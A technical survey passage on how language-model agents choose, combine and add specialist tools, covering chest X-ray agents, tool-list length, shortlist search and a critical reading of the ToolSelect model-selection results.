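# Reliability of language-model agents that use specialist tools: choosing tools, combining their results and adding new ones

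## How an agent uses specialist tools, and where it can fail

A language-model agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop, reading each result and then either calling another tool or answering. Some tools are everyday programs, such as a calculator or a web search. Others are specialist tools, which are external models or programs for one kind of task that the agent can call but does not change. Examples include a chest X-ray classifier, a model that reads text in photographs, and a model that estimates how far away objects are. The agent combines the language model's general reasoning and ability to take questions in plain words with the specialist's skill at a narrow job.

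An agent that combines a general model with specialist tools can outperform either alone. *MedRAX* (Fallahpour, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents a chest X-ray agent built around GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, and tests it on 2,500 six-choice questions. The agent answered 63.1% correctly, compared with 56.4% for GPT-4o without tools and 39.5% for CheXagent, a chest X-ray model of the kind the agent calls. On one smaller set of questions, though, GPT-4o scored lower with the tools (82.9%) than without them (85.4%). An agent can pick the wrong tool, accept a wrong result, mishandle results that conflict, or lose its skill with old tools when its developers train it on a new one.

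### The loop on one chest X-ray

Suppose a user uploads a chest X-ray and asks the agent to mark the main disease on it, an example from Fallahpour and colleagues. The model starts with this request and a set of tool descriptions. In the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, each tool has a name, a plain-language description and a schema, which is a formal list of its inputs and their types (*Tools*, 2026). The model has no other information about a tool until a result comes back, so a misleading description can do harm before the agent calls anything. According to *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025), assertive wording or a claim that a tool is actively maintained can substantially shift which of several suitable tools a model picks, even when the tool itself is unchanged.

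Next, the model reasons that it must identify the disease before it can mark it, so it picks the classifier. A tool-choice error can occur at this step if the agent calls an unsuitable tool, or calls none when it needs one. Calling the grounding tool first would be such an error, because that tool finds the region of an image that matches a phrase, and the agent does not yet have a diagnosis to look for.

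It then fills in the inputs, in this case the location of the image file. The model writes a structured request, other software carries it out, and the result goes back into the conversation, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains for the Claude models. The agent can choose the right tool and still send it the wrong patient's image, which is an input error rather than a tool-choice error. Missing information is a common cause of input errors. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on agent failures, reports that models tend to invent a plausible value for a missing input when they should ask the user.

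The classifier covers 18 conditions. It returns 95% for effusion (fluid around the lung) and 86% for atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung). If the call had failed outright, the Model Context Protocol would have let the tool return an error flag, with a message the model could use to correct its request and try again. A silent fault raises no flag, so a classifier that gave 95% for an effusion that was not there would return a message in exactly the same form.

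The model then has to read the result and decide what follows from it. It takes effusion as the most probable disease, calls the grounding tool with the phrase "pleural effusion", gets back the coordinates of a box, has another tool draw the box, and answers. Misreading a correct result can lead to a wrong answer. So can poor aggregation, the work of combining several tool results, which may conflict, into one answer. Fallahpour and colleagues describe a case in which their agent correctly identified a chest tube although one of its tools gave a different result, but they also report that it sometimes struggles when its classification and segmentation tools give conflicting results about subtle patterns. Errors can also compound over several calls, because the grounding tool looks for whatever phrase the agent took from the classifier.

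The last decision is when to stop. Ashraf, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *MedCTA*, ran 18 models on 107 clinical tasks that each needed two to four tool steps. In 99.2% of the runs, the model made fewer calls than the clinician-checked reference solution. They then supplied the correct tool at each step and left the model to write the inputs and the answer. The final-answer score rose from 31.54 to 49.50 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and from 31.32 to 66.40 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Choosing tools and continuing to call them evidently account for a large part of the failure. However, GPT-5.4 scored higher still, 60.74, with no tools at all. Stronger models have appeared since, so these scores are better evidence of where agents fail than of how often they fail today.

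### Two early designs: HuggingGPT and Toolformer

*HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) was one of two systems from early 2023 that set the pattern for much of what followed. It used ChatGPT as a controller for the models on Hugging Face, a public site where developers share them. ChatGPT split the user's request into tasks and chose a model for each based on the models' descriptions. The system then ran the models, and ChatGPT wrote up the results. Since the prompt could not hold thousands of descriptions, the system kept only models for the right type of task, ranked them by number of downloads and showed ChatGPT the top few. Downloads are a rough measure of quality, so the best model for a particular image might not be on the shortlist.

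In a human evaluation of HuggingGPT on 130 requests, with GPT-3.5 as the controller, raters judged 84.29% of its choices of model rational, but only 63.08% of the requests succeeded. HuggingGPT also planned all its tasks before it had any results, whereas the X-ray agent decides what to look for only after it has the classifier's scores.

In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-J, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters, to call five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search, a question-answering system and a translator. Given a handful of handwritten examples for each tool, GPT-J inserted possible calls into ordinary web text. A program ran each call and kept it only if the call and its result made the next words easier to predict, by a set margin, than they were with no call or with the call alone. The researchers then trained GPT-J further on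 the text with the remaining calls in it.

On ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems, the trained model solved 40.4%, against 14.8% when the researchers switched its calls off. It made at most one call per input and could not pass one tool's output to another, so it could not have carried out the X-ray sequence. Schick and colleagues also tested whether training had harmed the model's general language skill. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 9.9 to 10.3 on a set of Wikipedia articles, but it rose by the same amount in a copy trained on the same web text without any calls. The tool calls themselves therefore did no measurable damage. The Toolformer experiment could not show whether adding a tool later would damage the use of an earlier one, because the model learned all five together.

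### In the prompt or in the weights

An agent's behavior depends on its weights, which are the numbers set by training, and on its prompt, which is the text it is given. A developer can add a tool through either. In HuggingGPT, the developer adds a description of the tool to the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. The chest X-ray agent of Fallahpour and colleagues also takes new tools through the prompt, and needs only a definition of each tool's inputs, outputs and capabilities. Toolformer adds tools by fine-tuning, which changes the weights.

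Only fine-tuning can cause forgetting in the weights, because describing a new tool in the prompt doesn't change them. If the description is removed, the model is exactly as it was before. Fine-tuning on a new tool changes weights that also help produce calls to every other tool. It changes them in whatever way improves results on the new examples, and if none of those examples involves an old tool, the training does not measure any harm to the model's use of that tool. A large loss of earlier skills caused in this way is called catastrophic forgetting.

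Adding tools through a prompt can still disturb an agent's behaviour, because all its decisions, including those about old tools, now depend on a different text. *Continual Tool-Space Extension Learning for Multimodal Agents* (Seo, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared prompting with fine-tuning on DeepEyesV2, an agent that could already crop images, search and run code. With prompting, its score on MC-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning, fell from 38.4 to 27.1, while its score on VStar, a test of visual perception, hardly changed (81.7 to 82.2). Fine-tuning instead raised the MC-Bench score to 45.3 but lowered the VStar score to 75.9. A developer can reverse the loss from prompting by deleting the added text, but not the loss from fine-tuning.

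An agent can also leave a new tool largely unused, even when the tool is listed in its prompt. Liu, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *ToolAnchor*, gave three image tools to Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent trained mainly for text research, without training it further. On 100 questions about images, it averaged 24.18 web searches per question and 0.37 calls to the tool that draws boxes around objects, compared with 7.50 and 1.43 for Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro. Liu and colleagues call this pattern "behavioral inertia". However, the agent called a second new tool, which describes images in words, about as often as Gemini did.

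The two routes often mix. Anthropic trains its Claude models on the exact schemas of a few common tools, such as those for running shell commands and editing files, and says that the models call these more reliably than custom tools that do the same job. Such training may also make an agent depend on surface details. One experiment in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) replaced the name of a price-lookup tool with a meaningless label. The base model kept 70% of its accuracy with that tool, while an early fine-tuning checkpoint kept 32%. With a distance calculator, both kept about 78%, so the effect depends heavily on the tool.

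### Four training methods

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model further by adjusting its weights so that it imitates example outputs. For an agent, each example is a whole run: the question, the reasoning, the tool calls, their results and the answer. Training makes the words the agent should write more probable. Seo and colleagues exclude the tool results from this target because the tool writes them. Xu (2026) points out in *AI Agent Systems* that, with plain imitation, a small departure from the examples can put the agent in a situation that none of them covers.

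Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts, scoring each one with a reward and making the behaviour behind high scores more likely. Besides correct answers, Seo and colleagues reward correct formatting and, among correct attempts, fewer tool calls. *Which Tool Response Should I Trust?* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach a chest X-ray agent which of its tools to rely on when they disagree. Training with reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation because every attempt has to run the tools.

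An adapter is a small set of added weights that the developer trains while the original weights stay fixed. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, to a weight matrix $W$, so that the model computes with $W + BA$. For a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000, an adapter of rank 16 has 128,000 trainable numbers instead of 16 million. Developers can train an adapter by imitation or by reward. Training an adapter takes less computation than training all the weights, but it does not by itself prevent forgetting, because $BA$ acts on every input, including those that call for an old tool. Switching the adapter off restores the old behaviour but also removes the new skill.

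Replay, or rehearsal, mixes some examples of using old tools into the training data for new ones. If the model gets worse at using an old tool, the errors show up during training, which can correct them. The developer has to keep the old examples or create new ones for the old tools, and the amount to rehearse grows with the number of tools.

### What the measures count

Tool-choice accuracy is the share of cases in which the agent names the right tool. Full-call accuracy is the share in which it also gives that tool the right inputs. If an agent picks the classifier in 80 of the 100 cases that need it, and sends the correct image in 60 of those 80, its tool-choice accuracy is 80% and its full-call accuracy is 60%.

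Task success is the share of tasks that end in a correct answer, and it can differ from accuracy in choosing tools and in giving them the right inputs. In the tests by Ashraf and colleagues, GPT-5.4 scored 23.46 for choosing the next tool, 12.61 for the inputs and 31.54 for final answers. A model can reach a correct answer from its own knowledge after a bad tool call or no call, so task success alone does not show that the tools helped. Task success can also be lower than accuracy in choosing tools, as it was in HuggingGPT.

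Average forgetting applies when an agent learns tools one after another. It is the mean, over the old tools, of the best accuracy the agent ever had with a tool minus its accuracy now. For $K$ old tools:

$$F = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(a_k^{\text{best}} - a_k^{\text{now}}\right)$$

Suppose an agent has two old tools and its developers train it on a third. Its accuracy falls from 80% to 50% with the first tool and from 70% to 65% with the second, so average forgetting is (30 + 5) / 2 = 17.5 points. That average is far from either tool's loss, and a developer who relies mainly on the first tool would want the separate numbers. Average forgetting can also be low because the agent never learned to use the old tools well, since a tool that peaked at 10% accuracy can lose at most 10 points. The measure covers only old tools, so an agent left unchanged by its new training would show no forgetting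 even though it hadn't learned to use the third tool.

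## Choosing from a long list of tools

The chest X-ray agent of Fallahpour and colleagues chooses from a small set of tools. An agent connected to several servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) can easily have hundreds. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, often for one service such as GitHub or Slack. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reports that 143,202 MCP tools are for software development and that 85% of all MCP tools serve other fields, which implies a total of more than 900,000.

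### Why a longer list makes choosing harder

The application that runs the model usually collects the definitions of all tools on the connected servers and sends them with the user's request (*Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, 2026).

Tool definitions can take up much of the prompt. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the example of five servers with 58 tools, whose definitions use about 55,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) before the user has asked anything. The number of tools is only a rough guide to how much space they take up, since Slack's 11 tools use about 21,000 tokens and GitHub's 35 use about 26,000.

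A longer list is also more likely to contain tools that do similar things. Anthropic's engineers say that the most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and giving wrong inputs, especially when tools have similar names, such as "notification-send-user" and "notification-send-channel". If two tools seem to fit, most agents have no way to ask the user which one to call. Microsoft (2026) warns developers that the choice then depends on things they cannot see, such as where each tool sits in the prompt, and may change from one run to the next.

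Sometimes two tools have exactly the same name. *Tool-space Interference*, by Easterbrook and Payne, reports that model providers reject a request containing such a pair, so many applications put the server's name in front of the tool's name. That makes the request valid, but the model still has to choose between two "search" tools.

### Microsoft Research's survey of tool servers

Microsoft Research's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* uses the term "tool-space interference" for the wider problem of individually reasonable tools making an agent less effective when it has them together. The agent may take more steps, use more tokens, recover badly from errors or fail at the task. Suppose an agent can already reach GitHub through a web browser and the command line, and its developer adds a GitHub server. The agent now has to choose among three routes at every step, and the routes do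 not share state. If it switches branches in the browser, the command line stays on the old branch.

To see how common the conditions for interference are, the researchers launched and inspected 1,470 servers from two public registries in 2025. Most had four tools or fewer, but the largest had 256 and the next ten had more than 100 each. They found 775 tools that shared a name with another tool. The name "search" appeared on 32 servers, and there were many near-duplicates, such as "web_search", "search_web" and "websearch".

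They also called the tools where they could. One tool returned an average of 557,766 tokens, more than GPT-5 could process at once. Errors were often hard to detect. Of 5,983 results with no error flag, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 classified 3,536 as describing an error in their text.

The survey shows that long tool lists and confusable names are common among the servers, but it did not compare an agent's success on the same tasks with and without the extra tools. For the effect on performance, the researchers cite a separate experiment at IBM, which found a drop of up to 85% for some models.

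### How much accuracy falls

In that experiment, *LongFuncEval* (Kate, Pedapati and colleagues, 2025) used questions from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard test of tool calls. It placed the right tool among randomly chosen others and lengthened the list from about 49 tools to about 741. The score was full-call accuracy.

Some models were much less consistent than others. On the simplest set of questions, scores across all list lengths and positions ranged from 76% to 94% for GPT-4o, from 22% to 93% for Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 70B, and from zero to 94% for Mistral Large. Mistral Large's low scores were partly due to long-winded output and invented tool names, not just wrong choices from the list.

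The position of the right tool in the list also mattered. With about 741 tools, a small model called ToolACE-8B scored from 28% to 71% on the same questions when only that position changed. A developer who tests an agent with only one ordering of the tools could therefore get a badly misleading result.

These models are now old. *Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model from 2026, on simulated office tasks such as looking up invoices and messages. With every tool listed in the prompt, the model completed nine of ten tasks with 42 tools and eight of ten with 200. With 2,000 tools, it completed none, because the descriptions did not fit in its context window, the maximum amount of text it can read at once. Ten tasks are too few to show whether accuracy really fell between 42 and 200 tools, but token use clearly rose, from about 16,000 per task to about 148,000.

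### Searching first and showing a shortlist

The usual remedy is to search the tool descriptions first and show the model only the best matches. The search may compare keywords or embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. A request and a tool description with similar meanings get similar numbers.

Gan and Sun (2025) report an often-quoted result for this method in *RAG-MCP*. They gave web-search tasks to Alibaba's qwen-max-0125. When the prompt listed every server's description, the model picked the right server 13.62% of the time. Filtering the list by keywords first raised this to 18.20%. Searching by meaning instead, and showing only the top match, raised it to 43.13%.

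The improvement is large, but the experiment is weak evidence about long lists. The prompt that listed everything averaged only 2,134 tokens, enough for perhaps ten descriptions of ordinary length. Gan and Sun describe 20 trials per method, but 20 trials can only give multiples of 5%, so it is unclear how many cases the percentages are based on. The model also saw just one description and had no choice to make, so the 43.13% mostly measures the search, which evidently ranked the wrong server first more often than the right one.

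In Anthropic's version, the model does the searching. Claude's prompt starts with a search tool, which takes about 500 tokens, and perhaps the three to five tools it uses most. When Claude needs another tool, it searches by keyword or text pattern, which adds the full definitions of the matching tools to its prompt. In Anthropic's internal tests with large tool libraries, this raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 49% to 74% and that of the later Opus 4.5 from 79.5% to 88.1%. Replacing Opus 4 with Opus 4.5 therefore improved accuracy more than adding the search to Opus 4 did. Anthropic doesn't describe the tasks or say how many tools there were.

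OpenAI tested tool search with GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, on 250 tasks with 36 MCP servers connected. Tool search cut token use by 47% and left accuracy unchanged, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 with native computer use mode*. Anthropic and OpenAI used different tests, so the three results do not establish a trend, but they fit the idea that stronger models need a shortlist less for accuracy and more to reduce cost.

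### Comparing a shortlist with chance

A longer shortlist is more likely to contain the right tool, but so is a longer list of tools picked at random. Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The 99% Success Paradox*, proposed a measure that takes this into account, called Bits-over-Random (BoR):

$$\text{BoR} = \log_2\left(\frac{P_{\text{obs}}}{P_{\text{rand}}}\right)$$

$P_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of requests for which the shortlist contains at least one suitable tool. $P_{\text{rand}}$ is the share that a random shortlist of the same length would achieve. A score of zero means that the search did no better than chance, and each extra bit means that it did twice as well. With $N$ tools in total, $R$ of them suitable and $K$ shown, the chance level is:

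$$P_{\text{rand}} = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-R}{K}}{\binom{N}{K}}$$

If 4 of 58 tools suit a request, a random shortlist of 5 contains at least one of them about 31% of the time. The shortlist misses them all only if all 4 are among the 53 tools left out, which has a probability of 53/58 × 52/57 × 51/56 × 50/55, or about 69%. A random shortlist of 20 leaves out 38 tools, and by the same calculation it contains a suitable tool about 83% of the time.

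Suppose a real search succeeds for 90% of requests with a list of 5 tools and for 95% with a list of 20. The longer list has a higher success rate but a lower BoR, at 0.2 bits compared with 1.5. If the agent sees all 58 tools, chance success is 100% and the BoR is zero.

Repantis, Singh and colleagues offer this last case as an explanation of why agents with many tools choose badly. The arithmetic does not establish that, because a BoR of zero means that the shortlist has excluded nothing, and the model may still choose well from the full list. Their test of a model's answers used documents, not tools. On 50 classification questions, accuracy fell from 66% to 50% when a keyword search supplied 100 documents instead of 10. BoR also counts a shortlist as a success if it has one suitable tool, which is too generous for a task that needs several.

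In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) then applied the measure to three sets of tools. They used reinforcement learning to train a small program that goes down the ranked search results and decides after each tool whether to stop. If the resulting shortlist includes the right tool, the reward is the BoR of a perfect search at that length, which is higher for shorter lists. Otherwise, the reward is zero.

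With 370 tools ranked by keyword, the program's shortlists contained the right tool 90.3% of the time and averaged 7.4 tools. Always showing 50 tools did hardly any better, at 90.8%. When embeddings replaced the keyword ranking, the program stopped after 1.4 tools on average and included the right one only 85.0% of the time, while always showing the top five included it 97.5% of the time. The reward favours short lists, which made the program stop too early when the search was good.

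The largest collection had 3,251 tools, but for each request the researchers built a set of 50 candidates that always included the right one. The longest list the search had to rank was therefore the one with 370 tools. On the sets of 50, showing the top five again did slightly better than the learned program (64.7% against 61.9%). However, the program found 16.7% of the tools that the search had ranked between 6th and 20th, which a list of the top five leaves out.

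### Missing from the shortlist, or shown but not chosen

A shortlist can fail because it omits the right tool, or because the model picks the wrong tool even when the right one is listed. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues separated these errors by giving Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 2026 model from Anthropic, their keyword-ranked shortlists for 120 requests and requiring it to pick exactly one tool for each request.

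| Tools shown | Right tool missing | Shown but not chosen | Right tool chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.0% | 0% | 65.0% |
| 2.2 on average (learned) | 23.1% | 5.2% | 71.7% |
| 5 | 15.8% | 10.9% | 73.3% |

Lengthening the list reduced the first error and increased the second. The fixed list of five beat the learned lengths by two requests out of 120, too small a difference to recommend either. The second error may also be overcounted. The collection includes functions with names such as "calc_area_triangle" and "calculate_triangle_area", but only one tool counted as right for each request, so some of Claude's "wrong" choices could have worked.

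How often a shortlist omits the right tool depends heavily on the collection. In *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026), a shortlist of 3 from 121 tools contained the right one 97.1% of the time. *Too Many Tools, Too Much Confusion?* (2026) reports that on ToolRet, a test with 43,000 tools, even strong search models put every tool a task needs in their top ten for fewer than 35% of tasks. In Rai's experiment, the search found the necessary tools 65% of the time among 200 tools and 44% among 2,000.

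Splitting a request into steps and searching separately for each can reduce these misses. With this method, the agent in *Too Many Tools, Too Much Confusion?* selected 49.4% of the needed tools on one test, up from 34.0%, and 34.7% on ToolRet, up from 30.0%. The paper recommends generous shortlists, on the grounds that the model can ignore an unneeded tool but can't select one that the search left out.

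That last point holds only if the agent gets a single search. The agent in *MCP-Zero* (2025) can ask for tools repeatedly as it works. Rai's results show how much the design of a second attempt matters. In an early version, an agent with an inadequate shortlist could request more tools without limit, and each request added long descriptions to its prompt. With 2,000 tools, it completed four of ten tasks and took an average of 223 seconds. Rai then had the agent search the full catalogue again and capped further requests at two. It completed nine of ten tasks in an average of 16 seconds, although the first search missed tools as often as before.

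### Is there a limit at 20 or 30 tools?

Popular advice often sets a fixed limit on the number of tools. The blog post *The Tool Explosion Problem* (tianpan.co, 2026) is subtitled "Why Your Agent Breaks at 30 Tools". OpenAI's guide for developers suggests fewer than 20, although Microsoft Research quotes it as calling this "just a soft suggestion" and advising developers to test different numbers.

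There is some support for a figure near 30. In a second experiment by Gan and Sun, the model succeeded more than 90% of the time when the right server was in the first 30 or so positions. Results were mixed from positions 31 to 70, and the model mostly failed beyond about 100. But the experiment tested only one kind of task, and the model was probably from early 2025. The blog post's argument about prompt space is weaker still. The argument is that 37 tools can use more than 6,000 tokens, which leaves little room in a context window of 4,000 to 8,000. But GPT-5.4 has a window of up to a million tokens, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*.

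Other results contradict a fixed limit of 30 tools. The shortest list that Kate and colleagues used had about 49 tools, and each model's best score on the simplest questions was between 81% and 94%. Rai compared a full list of 42 tools with shortlists averaging 2.6 tools, on 119 tasks per model. Qwen3.8-27B completed 85.7% of the tasks with the full list and 82.4% with the shortlists, and Google's Gemma 4 completed 86.6% with both. Only Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, much the weakest of the three, improved with the shortlists, from 36.1% to 56.3%. If agents became unreliable at 30 tools, all three models should have improved a great deal.

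Similarity between tools seems to matter at least as much as their number. GPT-4o reached 94% on BFCL questions with a list of 49 or more tools, most of them unrelated to the question. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much newer model, was given only the five closest matches that a search could find for questions from the same source. When the right tool was among them, it chose that tool only 87.1% of the time. The two experiments scored answers differently, so the gap means little, but a limit of 20 or 30 tools would have ruled out the first list and allowed the second.

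## Choosing among chest X-ray models that do the same task: ToolSelect

An agent can search tool descriptions to tell a chest X-ray classifier from an invoice lookup, but this is little help in choosing among 17 chest X-ray classifiers, because their descriptions would be nearly the same. *Picking the Right Specialist* (Saha, Strong and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case with ToolSelect, which picks one specialist model for each query. The agent's language model first identifies the type of task the user wants, and ToolSelect then chooses among the models that do it.

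Of the 55 models in the pool, 17 detect diseases, 19 write radiology reports, 6 find the region of an image that matches a phrase (visual grounding), and 13 answer multiple-choice questions about an X-ray (visual question answering, or VQA). The test set, ToolSelectBench, has 1,448 queries: 550 for disease detection, 156 for reports, 394 for grounding and 348 for VQA. The X-rays for disease detection come from two collections that the detectors were not trained on, Open-I and VinDr-CXR. Their scanners, patients and mix of diseases differ from those in the training data, as they would if a hospital installed a model developed at another hospital.

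### Why better descriptions would not settle the choice

Adding each model's accuracy to its description can be badly misleading. Of the 17 disease detectors, R-All had the highest accuracy on Open-I (84.08%) but the lowest F1 score (6.61%).

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right. Most diseases are absent from most X-rays, so a model can be accurate by almost always answering no. Recall is the share of real cases that the model finds, and precision is the share of its positive findings that are right. F1 combines the two, and is low if either is low:

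$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose 5 of 100 X-rays show pneumonia. A model that never reports pneumonia is 95% accurate, but its recall and F1 are zero. Another model reports it in 14 X-rays, including 4 of the 5 real cases. It is only 89% accurate, but its recall is 80% and its F1 is 42%.

R-All is close to the first kind of model, with a recall of 14.49% on Open-I. D-RSNA, another detector, is at the opposite extreme, with a recall of 54.16% and an accuracy of only 12.32%. Adding F1 scores to the descriptions would not solve the problem either, because the ranking depends on where the X-rays come from. The detector with the best F1 on Open-I ranked behind six others on VinDr-CXR.

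### How ToolSelect picks a model

To choose a model, ToolSelect uses a reference set of 16 to 64 past cases for each candidate. Each case includes an X-ray, the correct answer and the candidate's output. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor, Patra and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to systems that hand difficult decisions to a human expert. Such a system can assess a doctor it has not encountered before from a small set of that doctor's past decisions. In principle, a developer could likewise add a new X-ray model to ToolSelect by running the model on a few dozen cases, without retraining the selector.

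When a query arrives, ToolSelect converts the X-ray and the question into lists of numbers. An attention mechanism then compares the query with the X-rays in a candidate's reference set and gives the most similar ones the most weight. If the new X-ray shows an enlarged heart, for instance, the candidate's results on other enlarged hearts should count for more than its results on broken ribs. The weighted combination is a summary of how the candidate behaves on cases like this one. ToolSelect then gives each candidate $j$ a score:

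$$s_j = g(q, h_j, o_j, d_j)$$

Here $q$ represents the query, $h_j$ is the summary of similar past cases, $o_j$ is the candidate's output for the current X-ray, and $d_j$ is optional information about the model. The function $g$ is a small neural network that all candidates share. The scores become probabilities, and ToolSelect picks the candidate with the highest one:

$$\pi_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{k \in V} e^{s_k}}$$

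The set $V$ contains only the candidates that support the label being asked about. Excluding the other models, called masking, is necessary because the detectors were trained on different sets of diseases. For example, a model that was not trained to detect fractures should not be a candidate for a question about them.

Training changes the selector and leaves the specialist models as they are. Each candidate has a cost between 0 and 1 for each training case. In VQA the cost is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, while in grounding it falls as the predicted box overlaps more with the correct one. For $m$ candidates with costs $c_1$ to $c_m$, the loss that training tries to reduce is:

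$$L = -\sum_j w_j \log \pi_j, \qquad w_j = \sum_{k \neq j} c_k - m + 2$$

With two candidates, the weight on each is the other's cost. If the first has a cost of 0.3 and the second 0.6, their weights are 0.6 and 0.3, so training favours the first. With more candidates, the weights can be negative. If three of five candidates are right, each right one has a weight of −1 and each wrong one −2. Training then pushes the wrong candidates' probabilities down harder than the right ones', but the loss has no minimum because $\log \pi_j$ falls without limit as $\pi_j$ approaches zero. Saha and colleagues stop training early and add a term meant to discourage overconfident choices, which may limit this problem.

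### Results on the four tasks

ToolSelect scored higher than every individual model and every other selector tested on each task's main measure. The last two columns of the table show how much of the gap to the oracle it closed, measured from a random choice and from the best individual model.

| Task and measure | Random | Best single model | Best rival selector | ToolSelect | Oracle | Gap closed from random | Gap closed from best single |
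|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease detection, Open-I (F1) | 9.54 | 13.35 | 11.98 | 43.80 | 58.00 | 71% | 68% |
| Disease detection, VinDr-CXR (F1) | 20.81 | 24.81 | 24.44 | 59.88 | 66.22 | 86% | 85% |
| Reports (F1-RadGraph) | 11.71 | 16.33 | 22.40 | 24.17 | 27.70 | 78% | 69% |
| Grounding (mean overlap) | 32.41 | 40.66 | 45.94 | 50.08 | 56.20 | 74% | 61% |
| VQA (accuracy) | 46.49 | 63.22 | 63.74 | 72.01 | 96.49 | 51% | 26% |

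F1-RadGraph compares the clinical facts in a generated report with those in the radiologist's report. Mean overlap is the area that the predicted and correct boxes share, divided by the total area they cover.

For VQA, ToolSelect improved on a random choice by 25.52 points out of a possible 50.00, or 51%. But a developer without a selector can call the best single model every time instead of choosing at random. Measured from that baseline, ToolSelect achieved only 26% of the possible improvement.

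The F1 scores for disease detection look low partly because of how they are averaged. The oracle's recall was 61.11% on Open-I and 66.67% on VinDr-CXR, even though more than 98% of its decisions were right. These figures equal 11/18 and 12/18, so the average probably covers 18 diseases and counts a disease as zero if the test set has no case of it. This would lower every F1 score in the same proportion and leave the share of the gap closed unchanged.

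For reports, even the oracle reached only 27.70, so perfect selection from this pool would still produce poor reports. In one example that Saha and colleagues present as a success, the X-ray showed a 2.6 cm mass in the left lung. Five rival selectors chose CheXagent-8B, which reported clear lungs. ToolSelect chose a different model, whose report described an opacity in the right lung, which the radiologist had also thought possible. But that report also missed the mass, describing the left lung as clear.

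The tables give no error bars. With about 350 questions, the gain of nearly 9 points on VQA is probably too large to be due to chance. The lead of 1.77 points over the best competing method on 156 reports is much less certain.

### Some of the rivals made no real choice

Saha and colleagues compared ToolSelect with ten selectors adapted from language-model routing. A model router selects which of several language models answers a question, either to get a better answer or to save money.

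Several of these rivals seem to have called the same model every time. On Open-I, Graph Router and Causal LLM Router have the same scores as D-RSNA on all five measures, including accuracy (12.32%). On report writing, AutoMix has the same scores as LLaVA-1.5-13B, the weakest model in the pool at that task. Beating a selector that always calls a bad model shows little, so the best single model is usually the harder comparison.

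In that comparison, the single models and the selectors do not seem to have been tested on exactly the same cases. Elo Router always picks the top-ranked model, so its score should match that model's. On VQA, its 63.74% corresponds to 218 of 342 questions, while the best single model's 63.22% corresponds to 220 of 348. These are probably the same model on slightly different sets of questions, and the difference is harmless.

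It may matter more in grounding. Elo Router scored 20.43, which matches none of the six models. AutoMix and Causal LLM Router had identical scores on all 11 types of finding, which suggests that both always called the same model. If so, that model scored 45.94 on the cases used to test the selectors, and ToolSelect's advantage over it was about 4 points rather than the 9 that the table implies.

### Every candidate has to run first

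ToolSelect's score includes $o_j$, the candidate's output for the current X-ray, so ToolSelect can't score a candidate until that candidate has run. Saha and colleagues suggest that selection may reduce computation because the agent need not invoke all the models, although their formula needs an output from every eligible candidate. Running every candidate may be practical for small disease detectors, but the VQA pool includes a model with 30 billion parameters.

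Most of the competing methods use only the query, and such routers have a poor record of choosing the right model for a particular question. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 routing methods on five sets of questions. The top five methods differed by only 0.22 points on average, and even the best configurations were 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle. A simple method that looks up the most similar past questions was among the top two on every set. Using about 300,000 training questions, larger text encoders and further fine-tuning raised accuracy by an average of 1.24 points.

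Lu and colleagues argue that these routers mostly learn which models are strong overall. If only a few models can answer a question, and they are not among the strongest overall, the router tends not to choose them. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in routers choosing among 20 small language models. On questions that at most three of the 20 answered correctly, two of the leading routers were right less than 25% of the time.

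Lu and colleagues suggest giving routers some evidence of how each model is handling the question, such as part of its output. ToolSelect uses the whole output. It therefore requires a different amount of computation from a router that uses only the query, and a fair comparison would include other methods that use the models' answers.

Seeing the candidates' answers does not guarantee a large gain. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) tested both kinds of method on eight small language models. The best query-only router closed 7.5% to 14.4% of the gap between the best single model and the oracle, depending on the test. A verifier that also saw the candidates' answers raised accuracy on science questions from 87.3% to 89.3% but did no better than the best single model on the other three tests.

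A selector that sees the models' answers may also be learning to diagnose disease rather than learning which model to trust. If one detector reports pneumonia and another does not, choosing between them means making the diagnosis. ToolSelect has its own image encoder and trains on labelled X-rays from the same two collections used in the test, neither of which the detectors had seen. It could learn to recognise the diseases itself and then pick whichever detector's answer matches. This would fit the results, since F1 more than doubled on both collections while VQA accuracy rose by only 9 points. The agent would still give better answers, but it might not need 17 specialists. Comparing ToolSelect with an ordinary classifier trained on the same X-rays would help to test this, but the main results do not include that comparison.

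### The missing majority vote

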